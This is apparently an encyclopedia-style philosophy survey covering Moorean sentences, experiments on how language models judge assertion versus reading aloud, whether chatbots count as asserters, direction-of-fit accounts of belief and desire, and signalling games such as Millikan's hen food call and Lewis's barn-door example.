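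Philosophers disagree about what an asserter vouches for. On rival accounts, people should assert only what they know, what they believe, what they have good reason to believe or what is true. The accounts differ over a woman on a glass skywalk who has read the inspection reports and crossed safely many times, but still expects the glass to give way. She may say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" if good evidence is enough, but not if assertion requires belief. As in the visual illusion, how things seem to her conflicts with her evidence, but here she believes the appearance.

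Part of the absurdity of Moore's sentence arises even without speech. If someone silently judged that it was raining and that she didn't believe it, the second half of her judgement would be false, because in judging that it was raining she would believe it. Merely supposing the same thing is not strange, which supports Frege's view that judging a content is more than having it in mind. The worksheet shows that asserting a sentence is also more than uttering it.

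### Moorean sentences and language models

Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models respond to this difference. They used eleven models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They ran each model with and without step-by-step reasoning before its answer. They wrote three sentences for each of 200 propositions. For example, one Moorean sentence was "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The coherent version ended "but that's okay", and the contradiction ended "but it isn't". They told the model that someone called Robin had sincerely said one of these sentences, and asked whether what she said made sense.

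Overall, the models accepted coherent sentences most often, Moorean sentences less often, and contradictions least often. People rank the sentences in the same order, and only Claude Haiku with reasoning departed from it. To test whether the models had simply learned that the phrase "but I don't believe that" is suspicious, the researchers reworded the second half of the sentence or put other material between the halves. No family of models accepted the new versions more often than the originals.

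Zheng and colleagues then kept the sentence the same and changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks each pupil to read aloud the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. The sentence on Robin's worksheet is "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This change raised the models' acceptance of the Moorean sentence by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. The classroom setting alone does not explain the rise. Acceptance of the coherent sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. In a second control, Robin said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which was not on her worksheet. Acceptance of this fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. The second control is more informative because the models accepted the coherent sentence more readily to begin with, which left less room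 for a rise.

So the models' answers depended on whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it. But that may be because they had learned about Moore's paradox from philosophical texts. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their *reasoning traces*, the text a model writes before it answers.

To find out whether the models were thinking about speakers at all, the researchers used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of conversation. A listener in this framework interprets an utterance *u* by asking in which situations *s* a speaker would choose it:

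*L*(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) · *S*(*u* | *s*)

*P*(*s*) is how probable situation *s* was beforehand, and *S*(*u* | *s*) is how likely a speaker in that situation would be to say *u*. If a speaker would never say *u* in some situation, the listener should exclude that situation, however probable it was. The table shows, for each of four situations, whether Robin could sensibly say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."

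| The gate | Robin's evidence | Robin's belief | What she is doing | Sensible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | She saw that it was closed | It is closed | Asserting | No |
| Closed | None | None | Asserting | No |
| Closed | She saw that it was closed | It is open | Asserting | Yes |
| Open | She saw that it was open | It is open | Reading aloud | Yes |

A speaker who said whatever was true would get two of these cases wrong. She would say the sentence when she had no evidence about the gate, because it would be true, and she would refuse to read it aloud when the gate was open, because it would be false. The framework therefore needs a separate rule for each kind of act. A reader may say whatever is on the page, and someone making an assertion may say only what her evidence supports. If the rule for assertion instead requires belief, Robin may not assert the sentence when she believes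 the gate is open, even if she has seen that it is closed.

Zheng and colleagues used 50 of the propositions and 12 situations drawn from the models' own suggestions about why Robin might say such things. They asked each model how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each situation, and separately how likely each situation was, given what she had said. They call the first answers the model's "speaker" and the second its "listener". Most of the models' speakers followed the belief rule. When Robin had seen that the gate was closed but believed it was open, they rated her likely to say that it was not closed, and most did not rate her likely to say the Moorean sentence. But when the same models were given the Moorean sentence, they often answered that Robin might be in that situation.

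The listener matched the speaker in every situation in only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting. With reasoning, the average listener in each family accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that its speaker had excluded, compared with between 2% and 34% without reasoning. When the models reasoned about the Moorean sentence without any context, they rejected it in 70% of the traces by citing the paradox or the rule that assertion implies belief. The models never used Robin's evidence and beliefs in their traces to work out what she was entitled to assert, although a trace may not reflect how a model actually reached its answer.

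The mismatch is weaker evidence than the result about reading aloud. Someone who hears a strange remark has to explain it somehow, and she may settle on a situation where she would have expected the speaker to say something else. People's answers to the two sets of questions might not match either. Still, the models have probably learned which sentences are absurd to assert, rather than working this out from what assertion requires of a speaker.

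Robin was the speaker in all of these experiments. A model could judge Robin's assertions correctly without ever making one of its own, just as a referee can tell a foul from a fair tackle without playing football.

### Do chatbots make assertions?

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons for taking seriously the idea that chatbots assert things. First, chatbots plausibly have the function of giving people accurate information, and people would stop using them if they rarely did so. Second, they seem to switch between stating facts, asking questions, issuing warnings and telling stories. People complain when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact, but not when it makes something up for a story. Finally, much like people who have asserted something, chatbots can defend what they have said, explain it and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong.

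Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an asserter must produce sentences whose function is to describe the world, and must also be open to sanction by those she talks to, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, since the function of its outputs is to be probable rather than true. If developers train a model further to give correct answers, its sentences may have the function of describing the world, but Butlin and Viebahn think that even such a model is not open to sanction.

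Williams and Bayne explain that Butlin and Viebahn have a demanding idea of sanction. Other people must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. They illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting inaccurate readings, and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to them, but it would be odd to say that they had punished it, or that its readings were assertions. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system can have interests of the relevant kind only if it is conscious or cares about something, and they see little reason to believe this of current chatbots.

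This condition may be too strong. A dying man who confesses to a theft no longer has a reputation to protect, but he has certainly asserted that he took the money. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he belongs to a practice in which lying usually harms the liar, and that an asserter only needs to be capable of suffering such harm. But the example suggests that the harm matters because of what it does for the practice as a whole, and it is not obvious that only a being with interests could take part in it.

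Other critics object that chatbots do not act at all. A person can say "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone, and ants might by chance trace the same words in the sand. Neither has asserted anything, because the person didn't intend to inform anyone and the ants didn't intend to produce words. Some philosophers argue that chatbots are like the ants in this respect. They say a chatbot that gives a traveller wrong directions has only malfunctioned, whereas a person who does so may have made a mistake or may have done it on purpose. On their view, something that can't mislead people on purpose can't sincerely inform them either.

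Williams and Bayne think it is too early to draw this conclusion. A speaker need not believe what she asserts, since liars make assertions, but she probably needs the *capacity* to believe or disbelieve it. Experiments on activations suggest that some models have internal states that partly resemble beliefs. Other experiments have found states that guide a model through a task somewhat as an intention would. Whether a chatbot can mislead someone on purpose depends on whether it has such states and how it uses them, so the fact that it is a machine doesn't settle the question.

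A further objection is that assertion requires an understanding of other minds. Paul Grice's influential theory implies that an asserter intends her hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because he recognises it. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot understand other minds because such understanding is causal and the models cannot learn causal relations. The argument depends on its claim about causal relations, which is controversial. Williams and Bayne accept that models' reasoning about other people was brittle in the tests then available. But they doubt that even adults usually have intentions as complicated as those Grice describes when they speak, and it is unclear whether very young children have them at all.

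One way to avoid these objections is to say that someone else makes the assertion. If a father sends his daughter to buy flour, she does the talking, but the request is his. This explanation works for a talking clock or a recorded announcement. But nobody typically composes or approves a chatbot's answers before the user reads them, so it is hard to say who would be speaking through it. Another suggestion is that users merely pretend that a chatbot makes assertions, as children pretend that a cardboard box is a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in how well it supports the pretence.

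Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots *proto-asserters*. If a toddler answers "Zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today, it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went there. She may only partly understand her words, and she is barely aware of whether people find her credible. Williams and Bayne think she is on the way to making assertions, as a child who takes a few unsteady steps is on the way to walking. Chatbots have a different mixture of abilities. They grasp many words and the norms of assertion better than a toddler does, but they are not open to sanction in the full sense. A thermometer would not count as a proto-asserter, because it can't defend its readings or do anything else with language. Similarly, the philosopher Neri Marsili argues that machines' utterances meet different conceptions of assertion to different degrees.

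Some philosophers reply that nobody can half make an assertion, just as nobody can half make a bet. The abilities that assertion depends on do seem to come in degrees, since children acquire them gradually, but the reply has some force when we ask who is responsible for a particular statement. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that a cancerous lump is harmless. A doctor who said this would have to answer for it. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies for someone else doesn't tell us who must answer for what they say. He thinks responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, which leaves us to either deny that chatbots speak at all or broaden our idea of responsibility.

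Neither choice would settle whether anything inside the chatbot represented the lump as harmless. A system that nobody can hold to account might still have an internal state that is mistaken if the lump is cancer. Similarly, a pupil who reads aloud from a worksheet asserts nothing, but she still has her own beliefs about the gate.

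## How beliefs differ from desires and commands

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe compared two ways words and events can fail to match, using the case of a man who shops with a list that includes butter while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose the man picks up margarine by mistake. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in his record, and he can correct it by changing the word. "Butter" is also on the shopper's list, but there the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by writing "margarine" on the list. This is true whether he wrote the list himself, as an expression of his intention, or his wife gave it to him as an order.

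John Searle did most to popularise the name *direction of fit* for this difference. Beliefs have a *mind-to-world* direction of fit, because a mismatch with the world is a fault in the belief. Desires and intentions have a *world-to-mind* direction of fit, because a mismatch is, so to speak, a fault in the world. Searle illustrated the two directions with the story of Cinderella. When Cinderella buys shoes, she starts with her foot and looks for a shoe that fits it, while the prince starts with the shoe and looks for a foot that fits it. The fit between foot and shoe is the same in both cases, but the search starts from a different side.

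Searle applied the same distinction to speech. A statement or a guess has to match the world, so its direction of fit is *word-to-world*. The world has to come to match a command or a promise, so the direction is *world-to-word*. With Daniel Vanderveken, he added two special cases. An official who says "I declare you husband and wife" makes her words true by saying them, so they fit the world in both directions. Someone who says "I'm glad I married you" takes the marriage for granted, so the words have no direction of fit.

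Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, objects that Searle and others changed Anscombe's point when they extended it to desires. She wrote about intentions and orders, and compared a mistake in a record with a mistake in an action. But many unfulfilled desires involve no action. If a farmer wants rain and the day stays dry, nobody has done anything wrong, and the weather is not at fault. Frost's objection still allows that a false belief is a mistake, unlike an unfulfilled desire, but it is difficult to say what is true of desires instead.

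### What a command adds to a desire

A person can want something without telling anyone, but a command needs an addressee, and only the addressee can obey it. A person's desire for a glass of water is satisfied however she gets one. On Searle's account, a command is satisfied only if the hearer does the act because of the command, just as an intention is satisfied only if it causes what the person intended.

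A mother tells her son to shut the window. He doesn't hear her through his headphones, but he feels cold and shuts it anyway. Let *p* be the set of worlds in which the window is shut, *p*₁ the set in which the son shuts it, and *p*₂ the set in which he shuts it because she told him to. Then *p*₂ ⊂ *p*₁ ⊂ *p*. The actual world is in *p*₁ but not in *p*₂, so the mother has what she wanted although her son has not obeyed her. It would be odd to say he had disobeyed her. For many purposes it is enough that the actual world is in *p*₁, but a drill sergeant also cares whether it is in *p*₂.

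A person can give a command without wanting it to be obeyed. A sergeant who passes on an order from above may hope that his soldiers will refuse. An order expresses a desire the way a statement expresses a belief, and in both cases the speaker may be insincere. The words alone may not show whether the speaker is expressing a desire or a belief. In an example of Kissine's, someone who says "Water" may be asking for a drink or reporting that there is water nearby.

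### A reading and a setting

Consider a thermostat that reads 17 degrees and is set to 20. If the room is really at 15 degrees, the reading is mistaken. The setting is unfulfilled, but it is not mistaken. The reading and the setting can succeed or fail independently:

| Actual temperature | Reading of 17 | Setting of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | mistaken | unfulfilled |
| 17 | accurate | unfulfilled |
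| 20 | mistaken | fulfilled |

The thermostat turns the heater on when the reading, *r*, is below the setting, *s*. It detects the actual temperature, *T*, only through *r*. If *s* is 20 and the sensor always reads two degrees too high, the heater stops when *r* reaches 20, although *T* is only 18. The setting is still unfulfilled, but the thermostat does nothing more. An engineer who discovered the fault would recalibrate the sensor and leave the setting alone. If *r* is below *s* and the heater fails to start, the fault is in neither the reading nor the setting. This is the counterpart of Anscombe's mistake in action.

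If the afternoon sun warms the room to 20 degrees, the setting is fulfilled without any help from the heater. In this way the setting resembles a desire more than a command in Searle's strict sense, even though the owner entered it by turning a dial. Whether a number is the setting or the reading seems to depend on how the thermostat uses it, not on the number itself. If the engineer swapped the wires, so that the controller treated 20 as the reading and 17 as the setting, the heater would switch off. Philosophers disagree about whether the difference between beliefs and desires also depends on how they are used.

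### Norms for beliefs and desires

Several philosophers have tried to replace the figurative talk of "fault" and "responsibility" with something more literal. Two awkward cases help test their proposals. Martin's cat has been missing for a year, and he has found her collar beside a motorway. He still believes she is alive, mainly because he can't bear to think otherwise. Nora idly wishes she had heard Mozart play. A good account should count Martin's state as a belief, despite its origin, and group Nora's with desires.

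Mark Platts gave the best-known *normative* version, which says what ought to happen when mind and world don't match. People should give up false beliefs, whereas the world, "crudely", should change to fit their desires. Platts himself had doubts about the distinction. His version deals well with Martin, whose state is a belief, and one he ought to give up. It deals less well with Nora, because nobody can change the past, so it is hard to see how anybody ought to. Frost adds that there is no moral sense in which the world should change to fit someone's desire to commit a murder out of curiosity.

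Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, offers a more careful normative account. According to the summary in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* (Paar 2025), a state is a desire that *p* if, whenever *p* is false, the state gives the person a "subjective reason" to make *p* true. A subjective reason is roughly a reason from her own point of view. The would-be murderer could have such a reason even though he has much better reasons not to act on it. Nora's case is still a problem for the account, unless it is enough that she would have a reason to act if she could travel in time.

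Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, raise two objections to normative accounts. The first concerns the rule that people ought to give up beliefs with false contents but may keep desires with false contents. This rule assumes that beliefs can be true and desires can only be satisfied, the difference that direction of fit was supposed to explain. The second objection is that norms depend on prior differences between the things they govern. Murder is wrong because of what distinguishes it from other killings, and similarly, if beliefs ought to fit the evidence and desires need not, some prior difference between them must explain why. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, goes further and denies that belief has any special norms. In his view, whenever someone ought to believe something, the reasons are general ones, such as moral or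 personal value.

Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, argues that even if beliefs and desires each had their own norms, those norms would not separate them. He imagines offering someone a vast sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the wall. If she does believe it, the evidence gives her a reason to drop the belief and the money gives her a reason to keep it. Because these are different kinds of reason, a single state can be subject to both, and Law concludes that it can have both directions of fit. But the money gives her no reason to make pixies march along the wall, so on Gregory's account her state is not a desire that they do so. Law's example is therefore an objection only to versions on which any reason to keep a state counts towards its being a desire.

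### What happens when the evidence changes

Michael Smith tried to define direction of fit without using norms. On his account, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-*p*. A desire that *p* tends to endure in the same circumstances, and it disposes the person to bring it about that *p*. If Ruth opens the box and sees no key, her belief that the key is inside disappears. Leila's desire for it to be there survives, and she may fetch it.

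Smith worded his definition of belief to avoid circularity. We would not normally say that Ruth *perceives that* the box is empty unless she believes it, so a definition using that phrase would rely on the idea of belief. Smith instead refers to a perception *with the content that* something is so, which a person can have while thinking it is an illusion. Sobel and Copp argue that this wording makes the definition fail. For example, an experienced driver on a hot day often sees what look like puddles ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

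They add several other counterexamples. Fred is sure that it won't rain, though he admits that the black clouds make it look as if it will. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would change his mind. On Smith's definition, Fred, Jim and Martin would not have beliefs. Sue has a desire that disappears too easily to fit the definition. She supports whichever football team has been winning, currently the San Francisco 49ers. She really wants them to win, but her desire disappears when she sees that they are losing.

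Law considers a defence based on the word "tends". Sugar is soluble even though it won't dissolve in water already saturated with it. Similarly, Martin's belief might be disposed to disappear even though his grief prevents it from doing so. This seems a plausible description of Martin, who might change his mind if he became calmer. But Law points out that it doesn't work for someone who knows the Müller-Lyer illusion. However unequal the lines look to her, nothing suggests that her belief that they are equal is disposed to disappear.

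We could say instead that a belief tends to disappear when the person has a contrary perception that she accepts as evidence. That is more accurate, but it makes the account circular again, because accepting something as evidence is itself having a belief. Sobel and Copp also try leaving the contrary state unspecified, so that a belief that *p* is any state that tends to disappear when the person comes to have some state with the content that not-*p*. But this also fits some intentions and desires. An intention to visit Paris tends to disappear when the person forms a desire not to go, and a desire to see Paris tends to fade when she becomes content with never having seen it.

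The circularity matters less if the aim is not to define belief from nothing. Lloyd Humberstone, who proposed his own account, denied that this was the aim, and functionalists commonly define a whole set of mental states together, by their relations to one another and to perception and action. Sobel and Copp allow that an account of this kind may succeed, but think it would have to mention many differences between beliefs and desires, including their roles in inference. Smith seems to agree, since according to Frost he says in a footnote that by "direction of fit" he means whole packages of dispositions. Milliken's *In a Fitter Direction* (2008) concludes that the metaphor hides the complexity of what beliefs and desires do and that philosophers should abandon it.

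Nora's wish endures, but she does nothing about it, so it may not fit the other half of Smith's definition, which says that a desire disposes a person to act. Smith suggests that people can show a desire by being willing to buy tickets in a lottery for what they want, and Nora might well buy one for an evening in Vienna in 1785. Sobel and Copp reply that no lottery could offer what Sue wants, because she wants her team to win a fair contest, and a victory given as a prize would not be won that way. Lauria (2017), in *The 'Guise of the Ought-to-Be'*, describes a harder case, in which depression has taken away all of Romeo's dispositions to act but he still wants Juliet to be well. One could reply that the disposition is there and the depression blocks it, as the sugar in the water blocks solubility. But Lauria stipulates that the disposition is gone, and it is not obvious whether any desire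 would then remain.

### Intentions in the background

Humberstone explained direction of fit by further intentions that a person has about her own beliefs and desires. If B*p* means that she believes *p*, W*p* that she wants *p*, and the slash means "given that", the two intentions are:

- for belief, Intend(¬B*p* / ¬*p*)
- for desire, Intend(*p* / W*p*)

A believer intends not to believe *p* if *p* is false, and someone who desires *p* intends *p* to come about, given that she wants it.

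The account gives the right result for Martin. He doesn't want to believe that his cat is alive if she is dead, and people often fail to do what they intend. It would not cover someone determined to keep her faith whether or not it was true, though she surely has a belief. It also doesn't fit Nora, who can't intend to have heard Mozart. Frost raises a similar objection about desires that people feel alienated from. A man trying to give up smoking may badly want a cigarette but not intend to smoke one. Humberstone admits that "intend" is too strong in such cases, but Frost complains that Humberstone offers no better word.

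Frost also finds Humberstone's account circular. An intention is itself a state that the world has to match, so the account relies on one direction of fit to explain both. Gregory argues that the account faces a problem like the standard one for Smith's. It also seems to require too much of simple believers. A dog can believe there is a rabbit behind the hedge, but it probably has no intentions about what to believe.

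### Assuming and fantasising

Tom, who supposes that the key is in the box, is hard to place in any of these accounts. His supposition doesn't call for a change in the world, so it doesn't seem to be a kind of desire. But he has no reason to give it up when he learns that the box is empty, as he would with a belief. Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, concludes that philosophers have confused direction of fit with *revision conditions*, the conditions in which a person should change a state. Assuming and fantasising have the same direction of fit as belief, because they represent things as being a certain way, but they have different revision conditions. A belief that turns out to be false is open to revision because belief aims at truth, and assuming and fantasising don't have that aim.

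Archer defines a state's direction of fit by the inferences it can take part in. From "The office door is shut" and "If the office door is shut, Professor Smith is away", it follows that Professor Smith is away. This does not follow if the first premise is the order "Shut the office door!", because the order is consistent with the door being open. Beliefs behave like the statement and desires like the order. Someone pretending to be Harry Potter at a fantasy convention can also reason, within the pretence, that he is Harry Potter, that if he is Harry Potter then Voldemort killed his parents, and that Voldemort therefore killed his parents. The inference is valid even though he believes neither that he is Harry Potter nor that Voldemort killed his parents.

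Orders seem to imply other orders. For example, "Fight for freedom or acquiesce to authoritarianism!" and "Do not acquiesce to authoritarianism!" together seem to imply "Fight for freedom!" Archer argues that the ordinary definition of validity, on which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, doesn't apply to orders because they are neither true nor false. Everyday reasoning from desires also tends to run in the opposite direction from reasoning from beliefs. Someone who believes that the heater is on, and that the room will warm up if it is, concludes that the room will warm up. Someone who wants the room to warm up, and knows that it will if the heater is on, comes to want the heater on.

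On Archer's account, direction of fit separates Leila from Ruth and Tom but doesn't separate Ruth from Tom. A follower of Platts could reply that it should separate them too, and that a supposition has no direction of fit because nothing needs to change when it is false. This disagreement is partly about how to use a technical term. On either view, a state that takes part in inferences as a belief does may still be a supposition. To be assertive, it must also be open to correction when its content is false.

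### Beliefs about the future

Forecasts are a problem for the Cinderella comparison. Kissine observed that if it doesn't rain tomorrow, a forecast of rain is false and a desire for rain is unfulfilled for the same reason. Someone who wants rain tomorrow takes her desire as given and looks to the world to match it, and someone who believes it will rain also expects the world to come to match her belief. Smith's test doesn't help much either, because nobody today can perceive tomorrow's weather.

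Suppose that at noon a more sophisticated thermostat stores a forecast that the room will be at 20 degrees at six o'clock and a target of 20 degrees for the same time. If the room is at 18 degrees at six, both have failed. But if someone opens a window at three, a good forecast drops to 18, while the target stays at 20 and the heater turns up. The two can therefore be told apart before six by whether the new evidence changes them. This suggests that Smith was right to look at how states respond to information, but wrong to consider only perceptions that directly contradict them.

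Kissine's own solution is that a belief about a particular thing or event is satisfied only if the way the thing is present to the person's mind causes the belief. A future event can't cause anything now, so the causal link must go through something present, such as a cause of the event. Dark clouds, for example, can lead someone to believe that it will rain. For intentions, the causal link runs the other way, from the person's mind to the event. A desire can be satisfied without any causal link, so a woman who wants rain gets what she wanted if it rains, whatever the cause.

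This explains how a forecast can differ from an intention that has the same content. But it seems less helpful with Martin, whose belief comes from his hopes and not from any sign of his cat. Kissine could say that Martin has a belief whose causal condition is not met, but we would still need to know why that condition applies to Martin's state and not to a mere desire that the cat be alive.

### Desires as representations of value

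All of these accounts assume that a belief and a desire can have the same content and differ in some other way. Pearce (2016), in *A Pure Representationalist Account of Belief and Desire*, holds instead that they differ only in what they represent, because desires represent things as *rewarding*. He draws on neuroscientific theories of how animals learn to pursue goals, which posit representations of reward in the brain. If he is right, Ruth's belief represents the key as being in the box, whereas Leila's desire represents the key's being there as rewarding.

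This belongs to a long tradition in which to desire something is to see it as good. Lauria distinguishes three versions. In the first, desires are like perceptions, so going to the opera looks good to a person much as a wall looks white. In the second, a desire is a belief that something is good. In the third, goodness is part of how the desire represents its content, not part of the content itself, just as pastness is part of how a memory represents an event.

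One attraction of evaluative accounts is that they let desires explain dispositions to act. If wanting to go to the Metropolitan Opera is only being disposed to go there, then it is empty to say that Mary is disposed to go because she wants to. But Lauria argues that evaluative accounts have a similar problem, because they make it empty to explain a desire by an evaluation. He once wanted a paper plane, and he could explain this by saying that he found paper planes beautiful. The explanation seems informative, which it would not be if wanting the plane and seeing something good in it were the same state.

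Lauria's most serious objection is that evaluations have the wrong direction of fit. Suppose that Leila's desire represents the key's being in the box as good. That representation is accurate if it would be good for the key to be there, so it can be accurate even when the box is empty and her desire is unsatisfied. He also points out that people don't normally go on wanting what they know they have. Suppose that Sam wants to see Niagara Falls. Once he is standing in front of them, he can still think that seeing them is good, and he may want to *keep* seeing them, but it would be strange for him to say that he wants to see them.

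A defender of Pearce might reply that Leila's frustration consists in missing a reward and doesn't require a mismatch between anything in her mind and the world. But they would still have to explain how a desire differs from a belief about rewards, since a doctor can believe that running is rewarding and have no wish to run. Lauria thinks that a desire represents its content as what *ought to be*. He places this "ought" in the way the desire represents its content, which is closer to the traditional view that belief and desire are different attitudes to the same content.

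### What to look for in a system

To tell whether a state in a brain or a machine is more like a belief or a desire, investigators would look for different things depending on which account they accept.

| Account | Evidence of a belief that *p* | Evidence of a desire that *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Normative (Platts, Gregory) | the system ought to drop the state if *p* is false | the state gives the system a reason to make *p* true |
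| Dispositional (Smith) | the state tends to disappear when there are signs that *p* is false | the state persists and leads to action that would bring *p* about |
| Background intentions (Humberstone) | the system intends not to hold the state if *p* is false | the system intends that *p* come about |
| Inferential (Archer) | with "if *p*, then *q*", the state supports the conclusion *q* | the state supports conclusions of the kind that follow from orders |
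| Causal (Kissine) | the state depends on the right causal link to what it is about | the state needs no such link, though an intention must cause what satisfies it |
| Content (Pearce) | the state does not represent *p* as rewarding | the state represents *p* as rewarding |

The dispositional and inferential accounts are the easiest to turn into experiments, because an investigator can change a system's evidence or premises and observe how it responds. Normative accounts are harder to use because she can't observe that a state ought to change. She would first have to know what the system is for or what gives it reasons. On Archer's account, she would also need a separate test to tell a belief from a supposition.

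Watching a single state is often not enough to tell whether it works like a belief or a command. Suppose a thermostat stores two numbers, its setting and its sensor's reading, and an engineer doesn't know which is which. One number stays at 20 while the room cools. It could be the setting, or the reading from a stuck sensor. To find out, she can raise that number to 25 while the other is 22. The heater will come on if the number is the setting and go off if it is the reading.

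## When a simple signal reports and when it commands

A thermostat has separate states for the current temperature and the target temperature, but some systems have a single state that seems to both report and command. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. The call seems to report that there is food and to order the chicks to come and eat it. We can ask which of these it does without supposing that hens or chicks have beliefs and desires. Some philosophers answer by looking at the call's biological function. Others measure how much a signal reveals about the world and about what its receiver will do.

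### The hen's food call

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) argues from function. She describes a sign as passing from a *producer* to a *consumer*, here from the hen to the chicks. The sign's function is roughly what earlier signs of that type did that explains why animals still produce them. Something can have a function it seldom performs. For example, the function of blinking is to protect the eye, but people often blink when nothing is about to get in.

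A sign is *directive* if its function is to guide its consumer to bring about its condition of satisfaction. It is *descriptive* if that condition must hold for the consumer's response to work as it should. A woman's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet is descriptive, because acting on it will keep her dry in the normal way only if the umbrella is there.

The food call meets both definitions. Its function is to bring the chicks to food, and it can help feed them only if food is there. If a dog keeps the chicks away from the food, the call is accurate but unfulfilled. If there is no food, the call is inaccurate even if the chicks come. Millikan calls such signs *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

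Millikan denies that the call is a report and a command joined together. A chick that received only a report would also need a desire to eat, and would have to infer from both what to do. The call leads to action without this inference. Millikan therefore thinks that pushmi-pullyu representations are more primitive than beliefs and desires. Pure descriptions are useful only to an animal that can store information it has no immediate use for, and pure directions only to one that can combine its goals with facts.

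Millikan says people use these representations too. A parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing what people do and telling the child what to do. An intention guides a person's action and also represents what she is going to do, so that she can plan around it. The two contents of an intention are the same, whereas the hen's food call has one content about food and another about what the chicks do. So we can't first identify a single content of the call and then ask whether the hen asserts or commands it. Millikan concludes, unlike Frege, that there is no content without an attitude or mood.

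The category may not pick out a special group of signs. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, then theories of content based on function imply that all representations are. The belief about the umbrella would then also be directive, and Millikan could no longer contrast it with the food call. One reply is that the contrast depends on whether an animal must infer something before it acts, which we can investigate without accepting any particular theory of content.

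### Lewis's signalling game

David Lewis used simple games in 1969 to explain how signals could acquire meaning by convention. In the simplest one, a sender observes which of two equally likely states obtains and sends one of two signals. A receiver who can't observe the state then chooses between two acts, each of which is right in a different state. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver chooses the right act and 0 otherwise. *Communication and Representation* (2020) treats this game as a minimal model of communication in general, including signalling inside an organism, so the players need not be people.

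Suppose that a barn in a cold country has a motorised door, which should always be shut. A sensor on the door sends either a high or a low voltage to the motor. Running the motor shuts an open door and opens a shut one. The payoffs are:

| | Motor runs | Motor stays off |
|---|---|---|
| Door open | 1 | 0 |
| Door shut | 0 | 1 |

If the sensor sends the same voltage whether the door is open or shut, the motor does the right thing only half the time. Two arrangements always succeed. In one, the sensor sends a high voltage when the door is open and a low one when it is shut, and the motor runs only on a high voltage. The other reverses the voltages. Lewis called such arrangements *signalling systems*. Each is a *strict Nash equilibrium*, which means that changing only the sensor's strategy or only the motor's would make the motor do the right thing less often.

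Players can reach a signalling system by trial and error. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) describes a learning model in which the sender has an urn for each state, containing a ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing a ball for each act. The players draw balls at random to decide what to do. When the act is right, each player puts back the ball it drew and adds another of the same kind, which makes the same choice more likely next time. Natural selection can also produce a signalling system. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger 2007) reports that in a standard model of evolution, populations playing the two-state game almost always reach one. If the states aren't equally likely, or there are more than two, a population can get stuck with signals that carry only part of the information, or none.

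To measure how much a signal *m* reveals about some fact *x*, we can compare the probability of *x* with and without the signal:

*I*(*x*; *m*) = log₂ [*P*(*x* | *m*) / *P*(*x*)]

The barn door is open half the time, and it is always open when the voltage is high. A high voltage therefore carries log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit of information about the door. The motor also runs half the time, and always when the voltage is high, so a high voltage carries 1 bit about the motor as well. A low voltage also carries 1 bit about each. We therefore can't tell from the amount of information whether a high voltage is the report "The door is open" or the command "Run the motor". *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (Franke, 2012) describes the meanings that evolve in such games as hybrids of assertions and directives.

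### Where to connect the thermometer

Now suppose the barn is somewhere milder, where the door should be shut on cold days and open on warm ones. Cold and warm days are equally common, and the door's starting position is independent of the weather. The motor should run if the door is open on a cold day or shut on a warm day. The farmer buys a thermometer, which she can connect to either the motor or the sensor.

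If she connects it to the motor, the sensor can send a high voltage whenever the door is open, and the motor can combine this with the temperature. After a high voltage, the door is certainly open, but the motor runs only if the day is cold. The probability that it runs is ½, as it was before the signal. So a high voltage carries 1 bit about the door and log₂(½ / ½) = 0 bits about the act. The signal works as a report because the receiver uses other information to choose between the acts.

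If she connects the thermometer to the sensor, the sensor can send a high voltage whenever the motor should run. The motor then always runs after a high voltage, but the door is open on only half of those occasions. The signal carries 1 bit about the act and 0 bits about the door, and it works as a command. The door ends up in the right position every day in all three barns:

| Barn | Bits about the door | Bits about the act |
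|---|---|---|
| Cold country, no thermometer | 1 | 1 |
| Thermometer connected to the motor | 1 | 0 |
| Thermometer connected to the sensor | 0 | 1 |

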